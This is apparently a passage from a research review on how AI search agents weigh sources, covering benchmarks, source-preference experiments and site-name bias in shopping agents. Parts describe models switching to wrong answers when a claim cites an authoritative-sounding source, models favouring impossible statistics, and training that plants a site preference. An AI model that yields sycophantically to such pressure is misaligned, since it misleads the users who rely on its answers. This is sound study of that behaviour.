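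The choice of questions adds to this, because a good BrowseComp question has one short answer that nobody disputes once they have found it. "How long does cooked rice keep?" would make a poor question, because official bodies and popular websites disagree and the right answer may vary by country. Yet users most need an agent to weigh its sources when it answers questions like this one.

Because the documents in BrowseComp-Plus are labelled, Chen and colleagues could measure what share of an agent's cited documents were labelled as evidence (precision) and what share of all the evidence documents the agent cited (recall). With the better search tool, precision and recall were 83.4% and 62.3% for GPT-5, and 91.8% and 56.2% for o3. However, the labels record whether a document supports the reference answer, not whether its publisher is reliable, so an official table and an anonymous copy could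 both count as evidence. And because o3 looked for pages that agreed with a known answer, the benchmark has no systematic set of convincing pages that support a wrong one.

Scoring the search as well as the answer fills some of the gaps left by scoring answers alone. *MiroEval* (2026) tested 13 deep research systems on 100 tasks and found that the rankings changed considerably depending on whether the systems were scored on their reports, the facts in them or the research process. The process scores covered breadth, depth, refinement, critical thinking and efficiency. They exposed weaknesses that the report scores missed, including statements in reports that evaluators couldn't trace back to the research. MiroThinker-H1, which came first overall, was built by the developers of the benchmark. MiroEval has no separate criterion for source reliability, although critical thinking may cover part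 of it, while SourceBench scores the cited pages themselves.

### When accuracy rewards good sources

Defenders of outcome rewards can reasonably reply that reliable sources are right more often, so an agent rewarded for correct answers should learn to use them without a separate reward. MiroEval offers some indirect support, since systems with better research processes also tended to produce better results overall.

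The argument can be made exact. Let $p_s$ be the probability that an attempt relying on source $s$ ends in an answer that matches the reference. The average reward for relying on $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s] = p_s$$

Training favours the agency over the blog if $p_{\text{agency}} > p_{\text{blog}}$. If the agency leads to a correct answer 95% of the time and the blog 60% of the time, many groups will contain successful attempts that used the agency and failed attempts that used the blog. Over enough questions, the agent can learn to prefer the agency.

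This works only under certain conditions:

- **The sources must disagree on the training questions.** If the blog copies the agency's figures correctly, $p_s$ is the same for both and the agent has no reason to prefer the original.
- **The reference answers must be right.** If they come from the blog, as could happen with synthetic questions, training rewards the blog's mistakes.
- **The agent must be able to tell who published each page.** With only a title and a passage, it may have no publisher's name to associate with success.
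- **The better source must be usable.** Suppose the agency's figures are right 98% of the time and the blog's 90%, but the agency's site blocks 15% of visits and the agent then fails. Its success rate with the agency is 0.98 × 0.85 = 83%, so the outcome reward favours the blog.

What the agent learns about reliable sources must also carry over to sites it didn't see in training. An agent could learn that one food agency is reliable without learning to recognise others. It could also learn that official-looking pages are reliable and then trust an imitation.

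A developer can meet some of these conditions by choosing questions on which popular pages are wrong and an authoritative source is right, and by leaving web addresses in the results. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues similarly suggested training on questions selected to make the model fail and paying close attention to how raters judged trustworthiness.

Some questions have no agreed answer to score an agent against. To train an agent on the rice question, a developer must either pick one country's advice as correct or ask someone to judge the answers. If someone judges the answers, the agent learns whatever that person believes about food agencies and blogs, as WebGPT did from its raters.

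## Weighing conflicting claims by who makes them

Suppose the agent has opened both pages about rice and kept the publishers' names. The food agency's limit is one day and the recipe blog's is four. The agent can choose one figure, report both or blend them.

Web sources often contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 25% of open-domain questions led to contradictory evidence, even when the questions were clear. It also describes a case where Perplexity retrieved reliable documents that disagreed on whether everyone should get vaccinated, but answered yes and left out exceptions such as severe allergies.

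ConflictScore measures how well an answer acknowledges conflicts of this kind. For each claim in the answer, one version of the score compares the documents that contradict it, $D^-$, with those that support it, $D^+$:

$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}$$

Each document counts once toward the score, whoever published it. With only the agency and the blog in the results, "one day" and "four days" both score 0.5. The score can show that an answer leaves out a disagreement between sources, but not whether the agent chose the better source's claim. To test whether the source affects the answer, an experimenter has to change the source and keep the text the same.

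### An early test without addresses or dates

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an influential early experiment on conflicting web pages in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then searched Google for pages on both sides and cut each page down to its most relevant passage. A model had to answer each question using only one passage for "yes" and one for "no". The experiment did not involve weighing the claims by who made them.

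They measured how convincing a passage was by its win rate, the share of these contests in which the model gave the passage's answer. They paired each passage with at least five opposing ones and tested each pair in both orders, because models can favour a passage for its position. The five models included GPT-4, Claude Instant and LLaMA-2 Chat.

Relevance to the question mattered most. For every model except GPT-4, the passages closest in meaning to the question won much more often. Wan and colleagues then edited the passages and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding an opening line that stated the question a passage was about raised its win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a neutral tone either had no effect on its win rate or lowered it.

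The experiment couldn't test whether models ignore sources, although people often cite this result as evidence that they do. Wan and colleagues gave the models plain text without the web address, publication date or page headings, so a model could tell that a passage came from Reuters only if the passage named Reuters. The experiment does show that models ignored some signs of careful writing.

The missing dates also mattered. On whether Florida panthers are close to extinction, one passage described falling numbers and another described a recovery. Both could have been true when written, and dates would have shown the model which was current.

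### Invented facts from invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) restored the source names and tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They invented both the facts and the sources because a model's training may have included the answers to real questions or biased it for or against a particular newspaper.

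They started from 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, each described in a table. They made copies that differed in one detail, which gave 7,440 conflicting pairs. In one pair, the two tables gave different birth dates for a small business owner called Sarah Kim, 15 October 1986 and 14 August 1987. The altered details were about as plausible as the originals. When neither table had a source, the models chose the altered version between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time.

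The sources were of four types:

| Type | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Government agency | Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights |
| Newspaper | Hearthview District Daily Sun |
| Person | Matthew Chen |
| Social media user | @GrantedMortal7505 |

The model read the two tables and had to answer a question with A or B. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability that it gave to each letter, first without sources (the context $C$) and then with source $x$ on table A and source $y$ on table B (the context $C'$). The source preference is the difference:

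$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

The formula subtracts the first probability because a model may favor one answer even when neither has a source. In the rice example, suppose a model gives "one day" a probability of 70% without sources, perhaps because shorter limits are more common in its training data. Attributing one day to the agency and four days to a private person raises that probability to 80%. The source preference is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

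Schuster and colleagues averaged this difference over all the pairs and showed each pair in both orders. Many of the models strongly tended to choose the first or the second table, so a preference for a source had to be strong enough to overcome that tendency.

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one labelled "No source available". When both tables had sources, the overall ranking was

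$$\text{government} > \text{newspaper} > \text{people and social media users}$$

Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Each model's rankings were consistent, so a model that ranked government above newspapers and newspapers above people also ranked government above people. The overall ranking stayed the same when Schuster and colleagues reworded the instructions or replaced the letters with numbers. However, repeating the claim from the lower-ranked source could reverse a model's preference.

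The size of the preference varied greatly with the alternative. For Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, it was 29.6 points for government over no source but only 3.4 points for government over social media. Having any source at all made the most difference to this model's choices. This makes it more serious when an agent's notes omit source names, since a government agency's claim could lose to a stranger's claim if the notes kept only the stranger's username.

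The label "No source available" may exaggerate this effect by drawing attention to the missing source. When Schuster and colleagues removed the label and all mention of sources from the instructions, the advantage of having a source shrank. A claim from a person or social media user then did better than an unlabelled claim with some models and worse with others. An agent's notes would usually look more like this second version.

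Models' preferences also varied among sources of the same type, mainly by popularity. Every model tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. This preference disappeared when Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so it wasn't just a preference for large numbers. Most models only slightly favoured local newspapers, academic titles and older people.

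Other experiments also found that models respond more strongly to sources with more authority. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small open models medical questions with hints towards a wrong answer. The more expert the hint's supposed author, the more the hint swayed the models, although nobody had told them to rank the authors. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post, but their answers weren't always more accurate.

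Authority doesn't always help, however. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), four models moved further towards clearly false claims as the source became more prestigious, up to the World Health Organization. With absolutist claims, they instead moved further away as the source's prestige increased. A ranking of sources measured on birth dates may not hold for such claims.

### Real news sites

Much of what a search agent retrieves comes from sites of the same general kind, some careful and some not. Users need the agent to tell these sites apart, as well as to tell a registry from a stranger. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can distinguish careful sites from careless ones of the same kind.

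The researchers chose 132 real news sites, 22 for each combination of high or low reliability and high, medium or low popularity. The reliability scores combined ratings from several organisations, and the popularity scores came from a public ranking of web domains. Because reliability and popularity varied separately, the experiment could measure the effect of each.

The 4,248 questions all had numbers for answers. They came from trivia sets, real search queries, US opinion surveys and World Bank statistics. Each trial had three steps:

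1. The model answers the question from memory. Call this answer $P_1$.
2. The researchers name a site and tell the model that the site "said the answer is" some number $C$. This claim is the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3.
3. They ask what the model thinks now and record the new answer, $P_2$.

The size of the change is $\Delta = |P_1 - P_2|$. Source discernment is the rank correlation between this change and the reliability of the site, $R_s$:

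$$\text{source discernment} = \rho(\Delta, R_s)$$

It would be 1 if a more reliable site always caused a larger change, and 0 if reliability and the size of the change were unrelated.

Suppose a model believes that a country had 4,000 cases of food poisoning, and a news site reports 8,000. A discerning model might raise its estimate to 7,000 if the site is reliable and to 4,500 if it isn't, while an undiscerning model might raise it to 6,000 either way.

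Ashkinaze and colleagues ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models. Source discernment ranged from 0.019 to 0.06. The table lists seven of the models, with three other measures from the same trials.

| Model | Source discernment (chance: 0) | More reliable site caused the larger change (chance: 0.50) | Truth discernment (chance: 0) | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | 0.51 | −0.25 | 53% |
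| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.030 | 0.51 | 0.001 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.032 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.019 | 0.51 | −0.007 | 54% |

There were enough trials for even these correlations to be statistically above zero, but they are tiny. A correlation of 0.06 means that reliability accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in the ranked changes.

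The correlation may understate what the models can do, because it uses the raw size of each change. A question about national income allows far larger changes than one about the number of planets, so much of the variation could come from differences between questions. The second column avoids this problem by comparing pairs of trials with the same question and the same kind of error. Even there, the more reliable site caused the larger change only 51% or 52% of the time.

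Ties complicate this second measure because each counts as half a win. The models left their answer unchanged in about 48% of all trials, so many pairs must have been ties. But even if half of the pairs were ties, a score of 0.52 would mean that the reliable site won only 54% of the rest.

Popularity had about twice the effect of reliability, with an overall correlation of 0.07 compared with 0.03. Both effects are small, so popularity alone does not determine which sites' claims the models accept. The comparison is still fair because the problems with the correlation affect both figures alike. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to use popularity as a shortcut for judging trustworthiness.

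Larger and newer models did no better overall. GPT-4o scored higher than both GPT-4o mini and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-5 scored about half as high as GPT-4o and no higher than GPT-5 mini. The two generations of Gemini Flash scored the same.

Newer models did get better at judging the claims themselves. To measure this, Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated how much closer the claim was to the true answer $T$ than the model's first answer:

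$$I = |P_1 - T| - |C - T|$$

If the true figure is 5,000 and a model said 4,000, adopting a claim of 5,000 would reduce its error by 1,000 ($I = 1{,}000$), while adopting a claim of 10,000 would increase its error by 4,000 ($I = -4{,}000$). Truth discernment is the correlation between $\Delta$ and $I$. It rose from 0.08 for GPT-4o to 0.22 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, the highest share of any model tested.

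A model can recognise an unlikely number by comparing it with other things it knows. This check doesn't help when the model knows little about the subject, which is when people most want it to search. Across all trials, models that started with a wrong answer moved away from the truth (22.1% of trials) slightly more often than towards it (21.3%).

On the real web, a site's record is useful evidence, and the models had no way to know that this experiment was different. The researchers had paired sites and claims at random, so reliable sites were no more accurate than unreliable ones, and the models arguably lost nothing by ignoring the sites. Ordinary users seem to agree that reliability should matter. Of 144 US chatbot users who read the final wording of the survey, 96% agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a more reliable source.

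### Why both results can hold

One study found clear preferences between sources and the other found almost no discernment. The two fit together if models judge a source mainly by its type. A formula that Ashkinaze and colleagues use in their simulations makes this easy to see. It describes the new answer as a step from the old answer towards the claim:

$$P_2 = P_1 + \alpha\,(C - P_1)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 0 if the model ignores the claim and 1 if it adopts it. Suppose a model sets $\alpha$ by source type alone, using 0.8 for a government agency, 0.5 for a news site and 0.2 for a private person. The model's initial estimate is 4,000, and each source claims 8,000.

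| Source | Weight | New answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | 0.8 | 7,200 | 3,200 |
| Reliable news site | 0.5 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Unreliable news site | 0.5 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Private person | 0.2 | 4,800 | 800 |

Schuster and colleagues' test would detect a strong ranking in this model, but Ashkinaze and colleagues' test, which used only news sites, would give it a source discernment of zero.

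The two tasks also require different knowledge. A model can recognise "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" as a government office without having come across it before. But to judge how often a news site is wrong, it must have learned about that site in training, because the name doesn't show this. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate the sites, the ratings matched the expert scores only moderately (a correlation of 0.41). The models had therefore learned something about the sites, but they barely used it unless a prompt told them to rate the site first.

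The latest evidence suggests that models do take a source's reliability into account when the prompt states it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions the models had already answered correctly, adding a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models switched to the wrong option more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. They also switched more often as the source's stated record improved, in a line such as "This source has been correct on 90% of previous questions".

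Search results contain no line stating a source's track record, so the agent has to recall it from memory. A model could therefore do well in Shapira and colleagues' experiment and still treat a careful newspaper the same as a careless one.

A model may also trust search results more because they arrive through a tool. Shapira and colleagues found that a wrong answer was especially persuasive when it came from a lookup tool the model had called. Everything a search agent reads comes through a tool, so the agent might give a blog post some added authority for that reason. However, the tool in the experiment returned a single answer, while a search tool returns a list of pages that may disagree.

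How readily a model changes its answer is separate from how well it distinguishes between sources. In another of their tests, half of the suggested answers were right and half were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 98% of the suggestions from a source described as reliable and 78% of those from the user. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 27% and 21%, so it rejected more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

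Small differences in prestige also seem to have little effect in academic references. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) attached real and invented citations to true and false claims and gave the claims to seven models. Adding either kind of citation made the models produce more false statements, while the prestige of the journal or conference made a negligible difference.

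Source type is a plausible but unproven explanation, because the two main studies also differ in other ways. Schuster and colleagues gave the model conflicting claims from two sources about a fact it couldn't know, and measured probabilities, which can show even a slight preference. Ashkinaze and colleagues set one source against the model's own answer and recorded only the number the model gave. A direct test would use the second study's procedure with reliable and unreliable government agencies, newspapers and private blogs.

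Ranking sources by type is often a sensible start. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) judges how agents settle conflicts by a standard that ranks official regulatory documents first, followed by independent research institutions, credible media, company communications and personal blogs. The standard also favours recent sources for fast-changing facts, and an agent fails if it states a firm conclusion from weak sources when it has found no authoritative one.

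On the rice question, this standard would rank the agency well above the blog. But its third level is "credible media", so whoever applies it must already know which media are credible. Also, no fixed order suits every topic. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

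### When a source only sounds rigorous

A page can also gain influence from the way it presents its evidence. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and three Claude 4.5 models, a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one example, an analyst put customer retention at 49% while the consensus was about 82%. The researchers measured how far the model's estimate $\hat{y}$ moved from the others' average $c$ towards the dissenter's figure $a$:

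$$SPI = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

An estimate of 82% would score 0 and an estimate of 49% would score 1. If the model's final estimate were 60%, it would score (60 − 82)/(49 − 82) = 0.67.

A dissenter who gave only a number had almost no influence. Adding a plausible description of the method moved the models much of the way towards the dissenter's figure, and adding statistics moved them further. It made little difference whether the statistics were possible. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a survey of 2,400 people. GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 with valid statistics and 0.48 with impossible ones.

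When given only the retention claim and told to review its statistics, four of the six models identified the impossible margin every time, and the other two did so 95% and 97% of the time. But in the conversation they seldom flagged it, and when they did, they often endorsed the source anyway.

Wan and colleagues had found that references and technical language did not make a passage more convincing, so the two results seem to conflict. But the studies used different models and tasks. Wan and colleagues' models chose between two web passages on a yes-or-no question, while Pradhan and Goley's weighed four short messages about a number. A description of the method may have more influence when the other messages contain little else.

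A search agent could therefore favour a detailed blog post over a terse official page. If an agency writes "Keep cooked rice for no more than one day" and the blog describes a home experiment with sample sizes and percentages, the agent may favour the blog because it sounds more like research. Pradhan and Goley didn't test web pages or compare real publishers, so we don't know how often this happens in practice.

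### From the experiments to a real search

Most of these experiments restricted how the model could answer. Schuster and colleagues allowed only A or B, with no reasoning beforehand. When they added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom used it, even though nothing in the tables could settle the conflict. Eleven of the 13 models still ranked the sources in the same order. An agent that writes a paragraph can report both figures and name their publishers, which is often the best answer when official bodies disagree.

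Models may also behave differently on multiple-choice questions because the format resembles a test. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) therefore has models answer in their own words. It asks each question without a source, with a verified source that supports the right answer, and with the same source supporting a wrong one. If a model answers correctly without a source but gives the wrong answer when the source supports it, the endorsement changed its answer. The paper tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

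Ashkinaze and colleagues needed numerical answers so that they could measure how far an answer moved. Their results may not apply to questions such as whether a sweetener is safe, where an agent has to weigh explanations as well as figures. They also gave each site a single reliability score, although a site's reliability can vary by subject. Drugs.com, their example, is more credible about medicines than about films. Restricting the test to news sites, which cover many subjects, reduces this problem but leaves out the specialist sites and official agencies that an agent often needs.

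Neither study had the model find the conflicting claims in a real search. In the main experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, a user reports what a site said, and a model might reasonably discount such hearsay regardless of the site. They therefore repeated 2,000 trials each on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini with two other wordings. One told the model that it had searched the web and verified the site's claim, and the other presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed close to zero with both wordings.

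Besides the wording of a claim, a real search gives the agent surrounding text, rival pages and the chance to look further. For example, an agent that doubts a news site can open the original statistics. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests whether agents do look further. It keeps the task, the truthful records and the search tool the same, and adds one plausible document that directly states a conflicting answer. The agents did not consistently find and use the records when this easier answer was available. An agent may therefore fail to compare two sources because it never looks for the second.

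The models in the two main studies are also old by the standards of late 2026. The newest model Ashkinaze and colleagues tested was GPT-5, and Schuster and colleagues tested only open models, none newer than Gemma-3. Nobody has published source discernment scores for the models behind today's leading search agents. Shapira and colleagues found that some newer models respond to a source's stated record of accuracy, but models up to GPT-5 did not improve steadily, which is a reason not to assume that newer ones have learned which sites are accurate.

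## Choosing results by site name

A search agent often has to pick items from a list instead of answering a factual question. The person with the leftover rice might ask for an airtight glass container under $15, and the agent might find suitable ones on Amazon, Walmart, eBay and the site of a small kitchen shop. If the listings look equally good, the agent may choose which one to show the user based on the site's name.

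People also choose results by site name. *Domain bias in web search*, by Ieong, Mishra and colleagues, describes a blind test modelled on the Pepsi and Coke taste test. They found that a domain name could reverse a person's view of which of two pages was more relevant about 25% of the time.

### The same content under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, most of them small, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model had to choose between two AI-written news stories about the same event, two paraphrases of one real research abstract, or two identical product listings, with a different source for each option. Because the content was equivalent, a model that judged only the content would choose each source about half the time.

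The larger models strongly preferred some sources over others, and they ranked the sources similarly. Some of these preferences were sensible. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons for health papers but only 19% for computer vision papers. Best Buy, an electronics chain, won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries.

The models responded less sensibly to credentials. They consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. But some preferred news accounts with fewer followers, and their choices often changed when a source's age was given in years instead of as a founding year. They also failed to recognise some sources under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when shown its full name, but 53% when shown the handle @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues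 warn that impostors could exploit this weakness with deceptive names.

In a more realistic test, the models chose among real articles on 3,855 news events. AllSides, a news aggregator, had paired each event with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Showing the outlets' names substantially changed the larger models' choices, mostly in favour of left-leaning and centrist outlets. When Khan and colleagues swapped the outlets' names, the choices largely followed the names, so models could choose a right-leaning article when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

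The researchers then added an instruction that began "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources". It had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. The models' task was to pick the article with the best journalistic standards, and an outlet's record is arguably evidence of its standards, so using the name was not clearly a mistake in the original task. However, the models kept using it after the prompt told them not to.

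Prompts worked better when they specified what a model should look for. In a test with real Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to focus on price. With a similar instruction about delivery, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. It seems easier to make a model weigh a visible feature more heavily than to make it ignore a name.

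### A preference score for each site

Song and colleagues studied the same question in live search. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for accommodation and 2,536 for academic papers. Each agent wrote its own query, received up to ten results from Tavily and selected any number of them to show the user. It saw only titles, snippets and addresses and could not open a page.

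Real listings differ in quality and position, so a site may win often because its items are better or appear higher on the page. Song and colleagues controlled for both:

1. **Match the items.** A language model that couldn't see the sites' names read each title and snippet and judged which of the user's requirements the item met. The researchers then paired items from different sites that met exactly the same requirements. The judge agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.
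2. **Rotate the list.** The agent chose again for every rotation of the list. For example, a list of three items appeared as ABC, CAB and BCA, so each item had one turn in each position.
3. **Compare at the same position.** For each position, the researchers checked whether the agent selected item $i$ when it was there and item $j$ when it was there. The difference $D$ is 1 if the agent selected only $i$, −1 if it selected only $j$, and 0 if it selected both or neither.

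*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) handles position differently, by shuffling eight products at random on a mock shopping page. It also randomises their prices, ratings and tags such as "Sponsored".

Averaging $D$ for each site would flatter those that mostly faced unpopular rivals. Song and colleagues therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates ratings for all the sites together, much as a chess rating takes account of a player's opponents. If site $s$ has the rating $\beta_s$ and the average site has a rating of 0, the preference score is

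$$\tau_s = \frac{e^{\beta_s} - 1}{e^{\beta_s} + 1 + \nu e^{\beta_s/2}}$$

where $\nu$ reflects how common ties are. For instance, if $\beta_s = 0.4$ and $\nu = 2$, then $\tau_s$ is about 0.10. The agent would select an item from this site about 10 percentage points more often than an equally suitable item from an average site.

The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 12 models for some common sites.

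| Site | Type of request | Lowest score (points) | Highest score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 | +27 |
| eBay | Products | −18 | +23 |
| Booking.com | Accommodation | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Accommodation | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Accommodation | −52 | −19 |
| arXiv, an archive of research papers | Papers | +16 | +34 |
| Medium, a blogging site | Papers | −26 | −5 |

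Every model preferred some sites and avoided others for all three types of request, and the models mostly agreed on which. Some models preferred Amazon and eBay while GPT-5.4-nano avoided them, the only such split among the four most common sites for each type of request. Newer models in the Qwen and Llama families had stronger preferences than older ones.

A site's type doesn't fully explain these scores, though models seemed to judge sources mainly by type in the tests with news sites. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, which is also a general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half the models avoided Expedia, another hotel booking site.

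### When a worse item wins

Song and colleagues also paired items that met the same requirements, except that the better item met one more. They counted the comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. The figures below are medians across models and types of request.

| Site of the worse item | Site of the better item | How often the worse item won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Disfavoured | 68% |
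| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Disfavoured | Preferred | 2% |

Suppose the snippets describe two glass containers of the right size and price, only one of which is airtight. If the airtight one is on a disfavoured site and the other on a preferred site, an agent that selects just one will pick the wrong container about two times in three. If the sites are swapped, it will almost never make that mistake.

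The 68% figure probably overstates how often agents made a bad choice. The judge counted a feature as present only if the title or snippet gave evidence of it, so the "worse" container might be airtight too, even if its snippet doesn't mention it. The agent couldn't open the page to find out.

Some disfavoured sites were also poor places to find what the user wanted. For product requests, most models avoided YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit and Instagram. A video review can mention every feature the user wants without offering the product for sale, so an agent has good reason to prefer a shop's page. A Medium post can cover the right topic without being an academic paper. These comparisons can't separate the effect of a site's name from the effect of such differences between pages.

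### Hiding and swapping the names

To isolate the effect of the name, Song and colleagues replayed saved result lists to 11 of the models. They removed the addresses and replaced site names in the text with "the website". Restoring both raised the average score of preferred sites by 5.8 points and lowered that of disfavoured sites by 5.9 points. In nine of the 11 models, the address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change.

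They then ran the swap test from the first section. Each pair had one item from a preferred site and one from a disfavoured site, and both items met the same requirements. The agent had to choose one, first with the true addresses and then with the addresses swapped, and each version was shown in both orders. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the agents chose an item when it had the preferred site's address.

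| Model | Products | Accommodation | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 19.2 | 24.1 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

The difference was positive for every model and type of request, although a few of the accommodation results could be due to chance. The agents therefore favored some sites over others. The effect is probably larger here than in an ordinary search, because an agent that must choose between two equally good items has little else to base its choice on.

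The result for Llama-3.1-8B is surprising, because this model had almost no preference among shops in the earlier study by Khan and colleagues. The percentages of times it chose each of 70 shops had a standard deviation of only 1.35 points, compared with 19 points for news outlets in a similar test. The results may differ because the listings in that study gave the price and a full description, while the snippets in live search often left details out. The comparison is rough, and Llama-3.1-8B may also have tended to pick whichever listing came first, which would hide a preference between shops.

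### How a site becomes a shortcut

A model may learn to favour a site if that site often has the better item in the model's training data. Song and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. They used three small models and three pairs of invented sites, such as Kelto and Varnis.

In each training example, a model chose between two real products with invented site names. The correct choice was always the product that met one more requirement, whatever its site. The researchers varied only how often one site, the target, had the better product. After 5,000 training pairs, they tested the models on pairs of products that met the same requirements.

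| How often the target had the better product in training | How often models chose the target in the test |
|---|---|
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% |

When the target has the better product in 80% of the training pairs, a model can score 80% by choosing it by name alone. The models kept using this shortcut in the test, where it no longer helped them find the better product.

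The same method could remove a preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress between 53.7% and 62.7% of the time when the products were equally suitable. After training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it between 49.7% and 51.9% of the time. After training in which it had the better product only 20% of the time, they came to avoid Amazon.

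This supports the earlier argument that a model rewarded for correct choices can learn which sources are better without a separate reward for doing so. It also shows that what the model learns about sources depends on its training examples, so a developer who collects good listings from one shop and poor ones from another could accidentally create a preference for the first shop. Song and colleagues add that preferences could grow stronger if agents' selections become training data for later models.

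The experiment doesn't show how existing models acquired their preferences, but they may have learned them in training from a pattern like the one in the live searches. There, sites that met more of the users' requirements on average also had higher preference scores. Among the 20 most frequent sites, the correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for accommodation and 0.68 for papers. For news outlets, Khan and colleagues checked a simpler explanation, that models favour names that often appear in the same documents as the phrase "journalistic standards". The results didn't fit this explanation, because Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high.

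### Filling gaps and correcting assumptions

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they use the site to guess details missing from the search results. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a user wanted a *Mandalorian* children's outfit for under $50, and neither snippet gave a price. The agent chose the Walmart listing over the eBay one because of "typical Walmart pricing". In another example, it chose a rug from Home Depot because that site seemed more likely to show a clear price.

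Song and colleagues tried two remedies on five models. One was to add the missing price to both listings, using the same acceptable amount. The other was to change what the model assumed about the sites, and they tested two instructions for this. The first stated that the site "has no relation whatsoever to the product's price", and the second said that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the item from the preferred site.

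| Model | No remedy | Same price added to both | Told the site and price are unrelated | Told the disfavoured shop is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price helped every model, but some only slightly. Qwen3.5-27B still chose the preferred site more than 93% of the time, so guesses about price can explain only a small part of its preference. Outside an experiment, the agent would also have to find the real price, for example by opening the page.

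Telling models to ignore the link between site and price had almost no effect, much like the instruction to the news-reading models. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was cheap worked better, but it replaced one assumption with another that may be false, and the developer must know which shop the model disfavours.

### When a site's name should count

One view is that an agent should judge the item and ignore the site name. The user asked for an airtight container and didn't specify Walmart. An agent that favours famous sites may pass over a better product, and a small shop can lose the sale even after improving its listing. The weak source discernment in the news experiments also suggests that an agent's beliefs about sites can be inaccurate. If they are, using the name may only add errors.

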